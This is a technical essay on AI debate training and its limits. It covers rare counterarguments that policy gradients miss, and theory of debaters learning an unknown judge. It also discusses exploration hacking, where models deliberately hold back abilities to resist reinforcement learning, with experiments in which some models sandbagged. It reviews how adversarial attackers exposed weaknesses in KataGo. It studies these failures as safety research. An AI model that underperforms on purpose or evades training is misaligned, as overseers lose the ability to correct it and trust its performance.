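Suppose a false answer has one counterargument that defeats it, and a debater has a one-in-a-million chance of producing this counterargument on each attempt. Over 100,000 attempts, the probability that it comes up at least once is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^100,000 ≈ 9.5%.

In more than 90% of training runs, the debater never makes the argument, so policy-gradient training cannot reinforce it. Training instead reinforces the false answer, which keeps winning. The debater would need about three million attempts for a 95% chance of making the argument at least once.

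A single success doesn't help much. Suppose one weight θ sets the probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) of making the argument, which earns 1, while everything else earns 0. If p starts at one in a million and the step size is 1, a success raises θ by about 1 and p to about 2.7 in a million. The average gradient over all attempts is p(1 − p). If each step follows this average, p takes about a million steps to reach one half, and after 900,000 steps it is still only about 1 in 100,000. The reward curve would look flat for almost all of that time.

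Developers often train language models with GRPO, a method that has the model answer the same prompt several times and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) point out in *Exploration Hacking* that if every answer in the group earns the same reward, the rewards provide no learning signal. With 16 attempts per question, the debater in this example would get no signal from more than 99.99% of groups.

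Real networks have an advantage over this one-weight model because they use the same weights to produce all their arguments. A debater that wins by questioning the dosage in one drug trial becomes more likely to question it in another, even if it has never done so there. The one-weight model therefore applies mainly to counterarguments that have little in common with anything training already rewards. Adding randomness to the policy is unlikely to produce these. If a debater replaced 1% of its statements with 100 random tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, the chance of producing any particular statement that way would be about 1 in 10⁴⁷².

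### Theorems that assume the search away

Theorists can still prove results about games this large by assuming that the players have a way to find good moves. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*, treat debate as a repeated game with a fixed payoff table. Each player has an *oracle*, a procedure that takes the opponent's past moves and returns the move that would have earned the most against them. Each call counts as one unit of time, however many moves are available.

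Chen and colleagues cite a proof that, in general, no efficient algorithm can achieve low regret using a plain best-response oracle. They therefore assume a *smooth* oracle, which adds a random number to each move's total before choosing the highest, so an opponent can't predict the choice exactly. With N possible moves, a known algorithm has an expected total regret of about √(T ln N) over T rounds, ignoring a constant. For 100-token statements, N is about 10⁴⁷⁰ but ln N is only about 1,080, so the average regret falls to 0.05 after roughly 430,000 rounds. In small experiments with debating language models, adding noise to the feedback improved the outcome in some settings.

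Buzaglo, Golowich and Hazan (2025), in *The Hidden Game Problem*, add the assumption that every move in some unknown set of r moves earns more than any move outside it, whatever the opponent does. Their example is grammatically correct sentences. A best response is always in this set, so their algorithm can build a list of good moves by asking for best responses. Its *swap regret* is how much more it would have earned by consistently replacing each of its moves with some other move. This is at most about √(T r³ log r), which doesn't depend on N.

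The bound is useful only if r is small. If there are even two sensible choices for each token in a 100-token statement, r is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, and the guarantee requires more than 10⁹⁰ rounds. Ruling out nonsense also does not solve the harder part of debate, because a misleading argument can be as grammatical and relevant as an honest one.

In debate, the best response to a false argument is often the statement that exposes its flaw. An oracle supplies this statement in one step, even if a trained debater would produce it only once in a million attempts, or could not feasibly find it because the argument is obfuscated. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) points out that this work also assumes that the debaters never have to learn how the judge decides and that the equilibrium answer is correct.

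### Learning what an unknown judge accepts

Lechner and colleagues study debaters who know a set of possible judges but don't know which one is real. Each round t has four steps.

1. A yes-or-no question xₜ arrives.
2. One debater, the Proposer, gives an answer ŷₜ.
3. The Proposer and a Responder exchange a fixed number of arguments for and against that answer.
4. The judge reads the exchange and announces a verdict of yes or no.

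For every judge in the set, each question has exactly one answer that the Proposer can get the judge to reach no matter what the Responder says. That answer counts as the true answer, h(xₜ). A *mistake* is a round in which ŷₜ differs from h(xₜ), and M(T) is the number of mistakes in T rounds. The debaters see the verdicts but never the true answers, so they can't count their own mistakes.

In the paper's smallest example, the same question comes up every round. The Proposer can use argument A or argument B, and the Responder can argue for yes or for no. One of the Proposer's arguments is decisive, and the table shows how the judge rules.

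| | Responder argues for yes | Responder argues for no |
|---|---|---|
| **Proposer uses the decisive argument** | True answer | True answer |
| **Proposer uses the other argument** | Yes | No |

There are four possible judges, because the true answer may be yes or no and the decisive argument may be A or B. The Proposer has four combinations of answer and argument, and only one wins against every reply. Its best strategy is to choose a combination at random, keep it while it wins, and never use it again after it loses. Against the toughest opponent, it discards 0, 1, 2 or 3 combinations with equal probability, so it loses 1.5 rounds on average.

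The Responder's strategy depends on how the designer defines its aim. Suppose it tries to minimise its losses in the worst case, which is that the Proposer has the winning combination from the start and the Responder loses all T rounds whatever it does. Every strategy is equally good by this standard, including always agreeing with the Proposer. But if the Responder always agrees and the Proposer starts with the wrong answer and the argument that isn't decisive, the judge follows the Responder and accepts the wrong answer. The Proposer has won, so it never changes its choice. This happens at least a quarter of the time, so the expected number of mistakes is at least T/4, or 250 in 1,000 rounds, although the Proposer loses no more than 1.5 rounds on average.

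This pair is not at equilibrium, because the Responder could win every round by arguing the other side. Yet the Proposer's reward has reached its maximum and stopped changing.

Lechner and colleagues propose to leave out the rounds that the Responder could not have won and count only its other losses, which they call its regret. A Responder that always argues against the Proposer has no regret. The Proposer then loses with every combination except the right one, so it makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average. More generally, if R_P and R_R are the two debaters' regrets,

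M(T) ≤ R_P + R_R.

This is because the Responder can always win a round in which the Proposer's answer is wrong. The loss from such a round adds to the regret of whichever player loses it.

### Opposed and cooperating debaters

Debaters who work together to learn the true answers can do even better in this example. The Proposer uses argument A in the first round and B in the second, and the Responder argues for no both times. A yes verdict in either round shows that the true answer is yes, because the Responder's argument alone would have led to a no. Two no verdicts show that the true answer is no, since one of the two arguments was decisive. If the Proposer answers no in the first round and yes in the second, the debaters make exactly one mistake.

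Lechner and colleagues also describe a case in which low regret doesn't prevent mistakes. One question, e, has an unknown answer, which the judge always announces correctly, whatever the debaters say. There are also infinitely many other questions, all with the answer no. On each of these, the Proposer has to choose between two arguments without knowing which one the Responder can defeat. If every round uses a new one of these questions, the Proposer loses half of the rounds on average, so no strategy has a worst-case regret below T/2.

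A Proposer that guesses at random every time e appears also has a worst-case regret of T/2, so it counts as optimal. If e appears in every round, this Proposer makes T/2 mistakes on average. Cooperating debaters make at most one, because the first verdict on e reveals the answer.

Lechner and colleagues' theorem is about one particular pair of optimal strategies, so it doesn't establish their broader claim that adversarial debaters cannot learn in such cases. A Proposer that guesses only the first time e appears, and afterwards repeats the judge's verdict, has the same worst-case regret and makes at most one mistake. Their example therefore shows only that minimising worst-case regret doesn't guarantee learning.

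They suggest that training debaters to cooperate might be promising. But cooperating debaters would aim to minimise M(T), which a developer can't measure without knowing the true answers. If the developer instead rewarded both debaters for agreeing with the verdict, they would have a shared reason to mislead the judge.

For cooperating debaters who don't randomise, Lechner and colleagues work out exactly how many mistakes are unavoidable. An adversary chooses the questions and verdicts to cause as many mistakes as possible, but must always leave at least one judge in the set who would have given every verdict so far. At the end, the adversary picks the remaining judge by whose standard the debaters made the most mistakes. The *debate learning dimension* is the largest number of mistakes the adversary can force. It is 1 in both examples above. If it is infinite, no strategy of this kind can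 guarantee a limit on the number of mistakes.

The dimension measures how much the debaters could learn from the verdicts if they reasoned perfectly. The strategy that achieves it keeps track of every judge that is still possible and how many mistakes the debaters would have made under each. The theory does not show that networks trained by gradient descent would come close to it.

### When the judge is sometimes wrong

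Even perfect learners can make many mistakes if the judge makes errors. Lechner and colleagues prove that for every dimension d, there is a set of judges for which k misjudged rounds can force any debaters to make a number of mistakes proportional to dk.

Their construction again uses a single question, this time with 4d possible arguments. One possible judge always says no. Each of the others says yes only if a debater uses a particular argument, different for each judge. If the judge is reliable, the debaters can test two arguments in each round and finish in 2d rounds. If they alternate between answering yes and no until then, they make at most d mistakes.

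If an adversary turns the first k yes verdicts into no, the debaters have to test each argument up to k + 1 times before they can rule it out, and until then they have little idea which answer is true. Suppose d = 10, k = 5, and the real judge is equally likely to be the one that always says no or one of the other 40. Any strategy then makes at least about 25 mistakes on average in the first 100 rounds, even though the judge has been wrong at most five times.

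In ordinary online learning, the learner sees an answer after every round. If k of those answers are wrong, they add about k mistakes plus a term that grows more slowly, so over a long run the learner's error rate approaches the rate of wrong answers. In debate, the error rate may stay many times higher than the rate of wrong answers. However, Lechner and colleagues find a randomised strategy for cooperating debaters that limits the expected number of mistakes to 16dk. It runs 4k copies of the best error-free strategy, answers with the majority, and shows each verdict to only one copy, so a false verdict can mislead only that copy.

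Buhl and colleagues expect a judge's random errors to cancel out during training. This result doesn't contradict them, because the adversary suppresses exactly the verdicts that would have been informative. Systematic errors could have a similar effect. For example, a judge who rejects an unfamiliar statistical argument the first few times may teach the debaters to stop using it, even if the judge would have accepted it later.

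### Avoiding good arguments on purpose

A capable model might also avoid a winning argument deliberately, as in exploration hacking. Jang and colleagues give two conditions for telling this apart from bad luck or lack of ability. The model must almost never produce some highly rewarded behaviour on some of the training questions, and it must be able to produce that behaviour. It could show this ability when the question is worded slightly differently, or after a small change to its weights. For example, a debater has the ability but isn't using it if it never questions the dosage in one company's drug trials but spots the same flaw when the company's name is removed.

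These conditions do not include a motive, and Jang and colleagues offer the tests of ability only as possible heuristics. A debater could meet both conditions because of a bad habit picked up early in training. It is equally exploitable with or without a motive, but the remedy differs. If the debater was just unlucky, three million attempts would probably turn up the one-in-a-million argument, but a model that avoids the argument on purpose can also avoid it in the extra attempts.

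Exploration hacking is hard to distinguish from convergence because a policy gradient depends on how likely a move is and how much it earns, regardless of why the move is that likely. If a model makes its best argument once in a million attempts, the gradient towards that argument is tiny, and training appears to have reached a local equilibrium. Jang and colleagues describe three patterns a developer might see. If a model avoids all highly rewarded behaviour, its reward stays flat and the training run appears to have failed. If it allows some improvement, the reward rises and then levels off too low. It may also earn close to the maximum while avoiding only the behaviour the developer wanted to teach, in which case the developer can't detect the problem from the reward curve.

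Debate should discourage holding back to some extent, since a debater that holds back loses to one that doesn't. This pressure disappears if both debaters run on the same weights and hold back in the same way. Each then wins half the time, as evenly matched optimal debaters would.

### Whether models do this

UK AISI lists it as an open question whether exploration hacking occurs in practice. In 2025, Buhl and colleagues wrote that they knew very little about how serious the problem was. In 2026, Jang and colleagues tested whether models can resist training in this way and whether they are inclined to.

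To test whether models can resist training, Jang and colleagues created models of 14 billion parameters that held back on certain biology and programming tasks. Some of these models kept their scores low through further reinforcement learning that rewarded good answers, while still performing well on other tasks. Reinforcement learning can therefore fail to bring out an ability that a model has. Resisting was harder on programming tasks, where a model could earn partial credit, than on multiple-choice questions. This suggests that debates with graded payoffs may be safer than debates where a judge only picks a winner, although Jang and colleagues did not test debate.

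To test whether models are inclined to hold back, the researchers examined leading commercial models that had not been trained to do so. When a prompt told these models only that they were undergoing reinforcement learning, they rarely reasoned about avoiding changes to their weights. Most answered honestly or withheld information that seemed dangerous. When the prompt told them more, some did reason this way, and one model's accuracy fell by about 58 percentage points. But the fullest version of the prompt also encouraged strategic reasoning and supplied a plan for underperforming, so the result is better evidence that the model could carry out such a plan than that it would choose to.

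In a second test, 12 models could discover information about their training by reading files. A language model grader classified about 18% of responses as exploration hacking when the files contained the least information, and 23% when they contained the most. Jang and colleagues conclude that current models do not exploration hack spontaneously, mainly because they seldom act on this kind of reasoning. The 18% figure makes that conclusion less reassuring for models that routinely read files about their own training. But the scenarios were artificial, and the tests did not include further training, so they don't show whether the behaviour would have persisted through it.

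Jang and colleagues trained some models to hold back. Another language model that read only final outputs could tell these models apart from ones that were really less capable. Adding random noise to a model's weights normally makes it less accurate, but moderate noise temporarily improved the trained models on the programming tasks where they were holding back. Training on examples of good answers restored the hidden abilities within about 10 to 100 steps.

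These methods may work less well on a model that has learned by itself to hold back. The models in the experiments reasoned openly about underperforming, and their narrow training made the behaviour easy to disrupt with noise. Examples of good answers will also be scarce in debates on questions that people can't answer, because someone would first have to find the missing counterarguments.

### What an exploration guarantee would have to show

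Buhl and colleagues list several ideas for obtaining the exploration guarantee their safety case lacks, but consider none of them robust yet. One is to train an opponent against a frozen player, which directly measures how exploitable that player is. Most of the others involve estimating the missing reward or looking for signs of it inside the network.

*Best-of-n sampling* uses a second model that the developer trusts, probably a weaker one. The trusted model attempts the same task n times, and the developer keeps the attempt with the highest reward. Suppose the trusted model finds a winning counterargument in 2% of attempts. In 100 attempts, it finds at least one with probability 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. If the trained debater wins only 40% of the same debates, it would have earned more reward by exploring more.

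This method gives only a lower bound on the missing reward. If the trusted model has a one-in-a-million chance of finding the counterargument on each attempt, 100 attempts will almost certainly miss it, and the trained debater will appear to have nothing left to gain. The test is a guarantee only if the developer can show that the trusted model, given enough attempts, can find anything valuable that the stronger model might be hiding. The judge must also be reliable, because the argument with the highest reward out of 100 may be the one that best fools the judge.

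Another idea, suggested by UK AISI, is to train a model to predict how much a debater would gain from further exploration, which would spread the compute used for best-of-n sampling over many cases. The predictor would have to be accurate both for models that hold back and for those that have run out of improvements. In ordinary training runs, a flat reward curve often means that little remains to be gained, so a predictor trained only on such runs might also predict little gain for a model that was hiding an ability. Deliberately trained models could provide counterexamples, but the developer would still need evidence that the predictor is accurate for models that learn to hold back on their own.

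Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a network, might reveal why training has stopped improving a model. Buhl and colleagues suggest using formal explanations of a network's behaviour to predict whether it has reached equilibrium or failed to explore. These explanations would have to distinguish a debater that can't work out a counterargument from one that works it out but doesn't say it. A related proposal, based on singular learning theory, is to look for structure in the weights which suggests that some additional training data would have an unusually large effect on reward. Finding such data would be strong evidence that the model was missing something, but failing to find any would rule this out only if the developer could show that every important hidden ability leaves this kind of trace.

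Developers might also try to prevent exploration hacking during training. UK AISI asks whether rewarding randomness, or penalising departures from an earlier model, could prevent it without making training much slower. Experiments could test these methods on models deliberately trained to exploration hack. Buhl and colleagues suggest that success would support an argument that exploration hacking is unlikely in a particular system. That argument would again depend on how closely the test models resembled the real one.

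Any guarantee that relies on measured rewards also faces the difficulty of measuring them precisely enough. In the earlier example of prover-estimator debate, training had to come within about 0.00004 of equilibrium to guarantee 95% accuracy. If payoffs have a standard deviation of about 0.5 across debates, measuring their average to within a standard error of 0.00004 takes roughly 156 million debates. A developer could use far fewer debates to show that a debater was missing a large reward, but ruling out a gap of 0.00004 would require either the full 156 million or an argument that didn't depend on sampling.

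## Measuring the distance from equilibrium

To measure how far two trained policies are from equilibrium, a developer has to calculate how much each player could gain by switching to its best response. Finding a best response is easier than the original training in one respect, because the other player's policy stays fixed. But the measurement is exact only if the developer finds the true best response, which nobody can do in large games.

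### When a computer can search the whole game

In a small enough game, a program can compute a best response by working backwards. At the last decision in each line of play, it calculates how likely each hidden possibility is, given chance and the opponent's fixed policy, and picks the move with the highest average payoff. It then uses these results to choose a move at the previous decision, and so on back to the start. If a player has two moves in each of 100 situations, the program makes only 100 choices to find the best of 2¹⁰⁰ possible policies.

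Rudolph and colleagues wrote programs that measure exploitability in five games. One is a version of liar's dice. The others are tic-tac-toe and Hex on 3×3 boards where players can't see each other's pieces, each under two sets of rules. The games have between 6 and 27 million situations that a player can tell apart, and the programs usually take 30 to 90 seconds. Payoffs run from −1 to 1, so the maximum exploitability is 1.

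They compared seven training methods. Three were general policy-gradient methods, including PPO and magnetic mirror descent, and four were designed for games with hidden information. For each method and game, they tried 50 combinations of settings three times each, then ran the best five combinations ten more times. This came to 7,000 runs of 10 million steps each.

The general methods had the lowest exploitability overall, but they did not reach equilibrium in every game. In a check of their code, Rudolph and colleagues found that magnetic mirror descent reached an approximate exploitability of about 0.14 on one version of hidden tic-tac-toe and 0.20 on one version of hidden Hex. An algorithm that stores a separate entry for every situation reached about 0.001 or less on both games.

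One of the specialised methods, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), repeatedly trains a new best response to a mixture of its earlier policies. The algorithm it approximates is guaranteed to converge if it computes exact best responses. PSRO uses networks instead, and on all four board games, at least half of the settings gave an exploitability of about 0.99 or more, and only a tenth got below about 0.8. Rudolph and colleagues tested just one version of PSRO, and their early experiments suggested that all the methods would have kept improving after 10 million steps.

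Exact measurement also showed that the general methods got their best results on average when the bonus for staying random had a weight of 0.05 to 0.2, well above the default of 0 to 0.01 in popular software libraries. Earlier researchers may have missed this because they often compared methods by playing them against each other. Such matches make tuning harder, because A can beat B and B can beat C while C beats A. A developer who can't measure exploitability might therefore choose poor settings and blame the method.

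Even exact results may not carry over to larger games. Rudolph and colleagues point out that in the tiny games researchers usually use, a player meets the same few situations repeatedly and has to learn precise probabilities for each. In a large game, it has to play well in situations it has never seen. Their own games are much bigger than the usual ones, but debate still has far too many situations for any program to visit them all.

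### An attacker that gives only a lower bound

When a game is too large to search, a developer can build an *attacker*, a player designed to beat one fixed policy. No attacker can earn more on average than a best response, so if the attacker earns more than the value of the game, the excess is a lower bound on the policy's exploitability. If it earns less, the policy may be unexploitable or the attacker may be weak.

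In *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, Lisý and Bowling (2016) tested programs for two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, which can have more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points. Researchers had previously ranked such programs by tournament results. In a 2016 competition, less than 0.024 big blinds per hand separated any two of the top three programs. The big blind is the larger of the two forced opening bets.

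Lisý and Bowling's attacker keeps a probability for each of the 1,326 pairs of cards that its opponent might hold, and updates them after every action by consulting the opponent's policy. To choose its own action, it looks one step ahead and assumes that nobody will bet again. It values a bet of a at

f · P + (1 − f) · [w(P + a) − (1 − w)(c + a)],

where P is the money already in the pot, f is the probability that the opponent gives up, w is the attacker's probability of winning if the opponent stays in, and c is what the attacker must pay to match the last bet.

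They tested the programs that came second and third, Slumbot and Act1, and a program that distinguishes every possible hand but plans for only a few bet sizes. The table shows the attacker's average winnings in thousandths of a big blind per hand.

| Attacker's options | Slumbot | Act1 | Program that distinguishes every hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give up or match the last bet | 522 | 407 | −424 |
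| Also bet the pot or everything, in the last two rounds | 4,020 | 2,597 | −536 |
| 56 bet sizes, in all four rounds | 763 | 2,429 | 1,607 |
| 56 bet sizes, in the last two rounds | 3,763 | 3,302 | 2,403 |

A player who immediately folds every hand loses only 750. Slumbot and Act1 lose more than four times as much against this simple attacker, although they were almost level with the winner of the competition.

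This attacker can do worse when it has more options, which can never happen to a true best response. It wins 3,763 against Slumbot when it waits until the last two rounds to bet, but only 763 when it may bet from the start, because it bets too early and Slumbot folds. In the last column, the attacker had only a few bet sizes and lost 536 against a program that a true best response using the same sizes would have beaten by 90. With more bet sizes, it won 2,403. A developer who had stopped after the losing result would have had no evidence of a weakness that large.

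For the same reason, these figures can't rank the programs. Lisý and Bowling call Act1 the least exploitable of the competition programs they tested, but the attacker may have been worse at finding its weaknesses than the others'.

### When the attacker is a trained network

Developers can also train the attacker by reinforcement learning, which requires no expert knowledge of the game. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) uses this method to test Solly, a network that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker. New attackers won about 1.0 units a round against a version of Solly with very little training, but only about 0.25 against later versions. Solly was still exploitable, and the attackers may have won less because its remaining weaknesses were smaller or just because they were harder to find.

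An attacker's score sometimes proves that the attacker fell short of a best response. *GARIP* (2026) compares training methods on a zero-sum version of the coin-collecting game described earlier. It freezes each trained policy, trains a new attacker against it and uses the attacker's score as an estimate of exploitability. The estimates were −11.29 and −11.07 for two methods and +7.83 for a third. True exploitability can't be negative in a symmetric zero-sum game, because an attacker can always copy the frozen policy and tie. So the first two attackers scored at least 11 points below a best response. The first two policies may still have been more robust than the third, but the scores don't show how close either policy was to equilibrium.

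Matches between players show even less about their distance from equilibrium. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) reports that card-game agents that were closely matched against each other were 28 points apart when each faced an attacker trained against it. That comparison used only one training run per agent, so some of the difference may be luck. Results also depend on the attacker's training settings. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) tested six defended agents against 432 attackers, each with different settings. The settings that worked best against one agent often failed against the others, so a developer has to tune the attacker again for each new agent.

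### Go programs that lose to weak players

The strongest evidence that expert play can hide a large weakness comes from Go, in which players place stones on a grid and capture groups by surrounding them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo had learned by playing against itself, using the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on a single graphics processor. It can search a chosen number of positions before each move, and when it searches about 4,000, it is much stronger than any human.

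The attackers played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from their own moves. They could query KataGo's network about any position but had no access to its weights. Training started from random weights, partly so that the attackers would find KataGo's weaknesses instead of just becoming good at Go. Since a random player almost never beats a superhuman one, the researchers began with early versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as the attackers started to win.

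One attacker learned to trick KataGo into passing too soon, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It was trained with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo and won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. Wang and colleagues then blocked this trick with a rule about passing and trained another attacker, which led KataGo to build a ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. This attacker was trained with about 14% as much computation as KataGo and won 97.3% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move. Even when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move, the attacker won 72% of 50 games.

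If a win counts 1, a loss counts −1 and the players take each colour equally often, the value of the game is 0. A 97.3% win rate against KataGo then means its exploitability is at least about 0.95, out of a maximum of 1. Yet both attackers lose to human amateurs. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring. The attack was simple enough that a Go expert on the team learned it from game records and, playing without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online.

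KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The old attacker then lost all 50 games against a newer KataGo that searched just 32 positions per move. If the games are independent, 50 losses show with 95% confidence that this attacker wins less than 6% of the time, but this bound does not apply to other attackers. After Wang and colleagues trained the same attacker further, it won 47% of games, even though KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.

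*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested three defences more thoroughly, and new attackers beat all of them. The first defence was to train on many more of these special positions, as later KataGo networks had. The second was nine rounds of training an attacker and then training the defender against it. The third was to train a vision transformer to play Go, in case KataGo's architecture was to blame.

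| Defence | Attacker's win rate | Positions the defender searched per move |
|---|---|---|
| Special positions, December 2023 network | 91% | 512 |
| Special positions, May 2024 network | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds, first new attacker | 81% | 512 |
| Nine rounds, final attacker in the series | 42% | 65,536 |
| Vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

The attack in the first row used a new trick that gets KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, while the other attacks were variations on the ring. The first attack took 6% as much computation as training its target. Against the defender from the nine rounds, the attacker that won 81% of games used less than 5% of the defender's computation, and the one that won 42% used 26%.

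The nine rounds also show that a failed attack is weak evidence of robustness. The attackers in rounds five, six and eight did poorly, so the defenders in those rounds looked robust. But the round-nine attacker beat all of these defenders, even when they searched deeply. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier attackers had got stuck in local optima. The attacker that won 81% of games against the final defender won only 4% when the defender searched 4,096 positions, and further training didn't help. The final attacker won 42% against the same defender even when it searched 16 times as many positions.

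Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself causes the weakness. A network that plays only against opponents with its own strengths and habits gains little from exploring, and may settle into a local equilibrium. They suggest that PSRO, or the method behind the Stratego program DeepNash, might find and remove such attacks during training. PSRO's results were not encouraging in the games Rudolph and colleagues tested, although those games were very different from Go.

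### Stratego and the limits of a high ranking

Stratego is a board game in which players can't see the identities of each other's pieces. Its game tree is about 10¹⁷⁵ times larger than that of Go. DeepNash, which DeepMind presented in 2022, learned Stratego with Regularized Nash Dynamics, the method described earlier, and reached the all-time top three on an online platform for human players. This ranking shows that DeepNash wins against strong humans, but it doesn't measure how close the program came to equilibrium. Rudolph and colleagues' survey of earlier work lists no exact exploitability for DeepNash.

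*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers similar evidence for a strategy game in which players see only part of the map. Its agent stayed at the top of the public rankings for two months and beat the strongest humans and earlier programs. Such a record doesn't rule out exploitable weaknesses, since KataGo was also superhuman when a player worse than most amateurs was beating it almost every time. Human opponents search for weaknesses too, but they can miss them. KataGo had been public since 2019 and, as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had previously exploited the weaknesses this player used.

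### Proving that no better reply exists

A better attacker can raise the lower bound on exploitability, but a developer who wants to rely on equilibrium needs an upper bound. Computing one is easy with a full payoff table, but a game described by a short program can have far too many moves to try.

Suppose Bob's move is a list of n true-or-false values, and he scores 1 if they satisfy a certain logical formula and 0 if they don't. Alice has only one move, and Bob currently plays a list that scores 0. This is an equilibrium if no list satisfies the formula. Otherwise, Bob can gain 1 by changing his move. An attacker can show that it isn't an equilibrium by producing one list that satisfies the formula, which anyone can check. A developer who wants to show that it is an equilibrium has to rule out all 2ⁿ lists, unless the formula's structure allows a shorter proof.

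Checking an equilibrium in such games is therefore at least as hard as showing that a formula has no solution, and most computer scientists believe no algorithm can do this quickly for every formula. Allowing a small ε doesn't make checking easier, since Bob can gain either 1 or nothing. Grant Schoenebeck and Salil Vadhan analysed this checking problem in 2006 for games whose payoffs come from a logical circuit. Hardness in the worst case doesn't mean that every game is hard to check.

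Auctions are games with helpful structure. Suppose a trained bidder and a rival compete for an item, and the higher bidder wins and pays its own bid. The rival's bids are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5. If the item is worth 0.8 to the trained bidder, a bid of b up to 0.5 wins with probability 2b and earns 2b(0.8 − b) on average. A bid of 0.45 therefore earns 0.315. Trying every bid in steps of 0.01 shows that the best bid, 0.40, would earn 0.32, a gain of 0.005.

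This search skipped the bids in between, but none of them can earn much more. Average profit changes by at most 1.6 times the change in the bid, and every bid is within 0.005 of one the search tried. An untested bid can therefore earn at most 0.32 + 1.6 × 0.005 = 0.328, so the possible gain is at most 0.013. The average changes gradually only because the rival's bid varies. In a single auction, profit can jump because a tiny increase in a bid can turn a loss into a win.

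A complete check has to cover every value the item might have to the bidder. In 2023, Fabian Pieroth, Nils Kohring and Martin Bichler developed a way to do this for strategies that networks had learned in multi-stage auctions and contests. They proved that the method's error shrinks as the grid gets finer and the sample larger, provided the strategies change smoothly.

Nothing comparable is available for debate. Adding the word "not" to a statement can reverse the verdict, so testing one statement doesn't usefully limit what the payoff of a similar one could be. The payoff changes smoothly with a debater's weights, but with a trillion weights, testing every combination of just two values per weight would take 2 to the power of a trillion tests.

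### What a developer sees in debate

A developer who has finished training two debaters will usually have several reassuring signs, but each of them can also appear far from equilibrium.

| Sign | Other possible causes |
|---|---|
| The reward is flat | The game is zero-sum and one network plays both sides, progress is very slow, or a winning argument never comes up |
| Each debater wins half the time | Both run on the same weights, so they are evenly matched however badly they play |
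| The transcripts look plausible | Both debaters miss the same flaw, or they have learned what the judge finds convincing |
| New versions beat all the old ones | Training has removed the weaknesses that earlier opponents used, but not others |

The last sign, a steadily improving record against past opponents, is compatible with high exploitability. In the nine rounds that Tseng and colleagues ran, each new defender usually beat all the earlier attackers as long as it could search a little, but the final defender still lost to new attackers. This sign is the most tempting because it seems to rule out the cycles that often affect training in games.

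These signs still have some use as warnings. If new versions start losing to old ones, or one debater's reward swings up and down, the networks have not settled.

### Freezing one debater

Buhl and colleagues propose a more direct test. After debate training, the developer freezes Alice and continues to train Bob by reinforcement learning. They count it as evidence that Alice wasn't exploration hacking if Alice's reward doesn't fall much. UK AISI suggests the same test in its research agenda, and Wang and colleagues used essentially the same one on KataGo. A large fall in Alice's reward would be as conclusive as their result, since it would prove that Bob had not been playing a best response.

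A small fall is harder to interpret, even if Bob's training is perfect. In matching pennies, suppose Even always shows heads and Odd always shows tails. If the developer freezes Even and trains Odd further, Even's reward stays at −1, because Odd is already winning every round. Even passes the test although its exploitability is as high as possible. In debate, Alice could likewise be holding back an argument, and Bob could already have learned to take advantage of its absence.

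The developer can fix this by also freezing Bob and training Alice. In the example, Even would switch to tails and gain 2. If neither player can do better against the other's frozen strategy, the pair is at equilibrium. The developer can instead compare Alice's final reward with the value of the game, if it is known.

Both versions depend on the attacker coming close to a best response. If Bob continues from his current weights, he starts where training stopped improving him. More training of the same kind can show whether he was at a local optimum with Alice held fixed, but it is unlikely to find a very different policy that the original training missed. So if he finds no improvement, the developer has learned little about whether the local equilibrium is a global one.

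The Go attackers avoided this problem by starting from random weights. A debater with random weights can't write a sentence, so the developer has to start the attacker from a trained language model, and the most convenient choice is the one both debaters came from. If that model tends to overlook a certain statistical error, Alice may make the error and both Bob and the attacker may miss it. By starting from an early version of an attacker, Tseng and colleagues found the attack in which KataGo gives away stones. This suggests using a variety of starting points, which for debate could include models from other developers and earlier versions of Bob.

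Shared blind spots also make repeated tests less informative. Suppose there is a 50% chance that Alice has a serious weakness, and that each attacker has a 30% chance of finding it if it exists. If the attackers are independent, ten failed attacks lower the chance that she has the weakness to about 3%. Now suppose that if she has it, there is a 50% chance that all the attackers share a blind spot that hides it. Ten failed attacks then lower the chance only to 34%, and a hundred more would barely lower it further.

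The problem is worse if the attacker holds back on purpose. If Alice is exploration hacking, a Bob trained from the same model may avoid the same arguments, and would then fail to attack her weakness during the test, just as he did during training. A weaker, trusted model would not hold back on purpose, but it may be unable to find the weakness.

Developers do have some advantages over the researchers who attacked KataGo. They can use Alice's weights, read her reasoning, and let the attacker practise against weaker versions of her so that it wins some debates to learn from. But a thorough attack takes a lot of computation. In the nine rounds of Go training, the attackers took 18 times as much as the defenders. Buhl and colleagues also want to keep retraining the debaters during deployment, and each update produces a new policy that the earlier tests didn't cover.

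### Testing without an answer key

The rules of Go determine who wins, regardless of how highly KataGo rated its chances, so every game the attackers won was clear evidence that KataGo had made a mistake. In debate, a judge picks the winner, so an attacker learns whatever changes the verdict. If training Bob makes Alice lose more often, he may have learned to expose her false claims or to make the judge reject true ones. Alice is exploitable in either case, because the judge's verdicts determine the payoffs. But the developer should retrain her only in the first case and needs a better judge in the second.

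To tell these cases apart, the developer has to know which of Alice's answers were true, but debate is meant for questions that have no answer key. With a key, the developer would have less need to measure exploitability. If Alice got 5% of 1,000 random questions wrong, the developer could estimate her error rate to within about 1.4 percentage points with 95% confidence, without knowing either player's best response.

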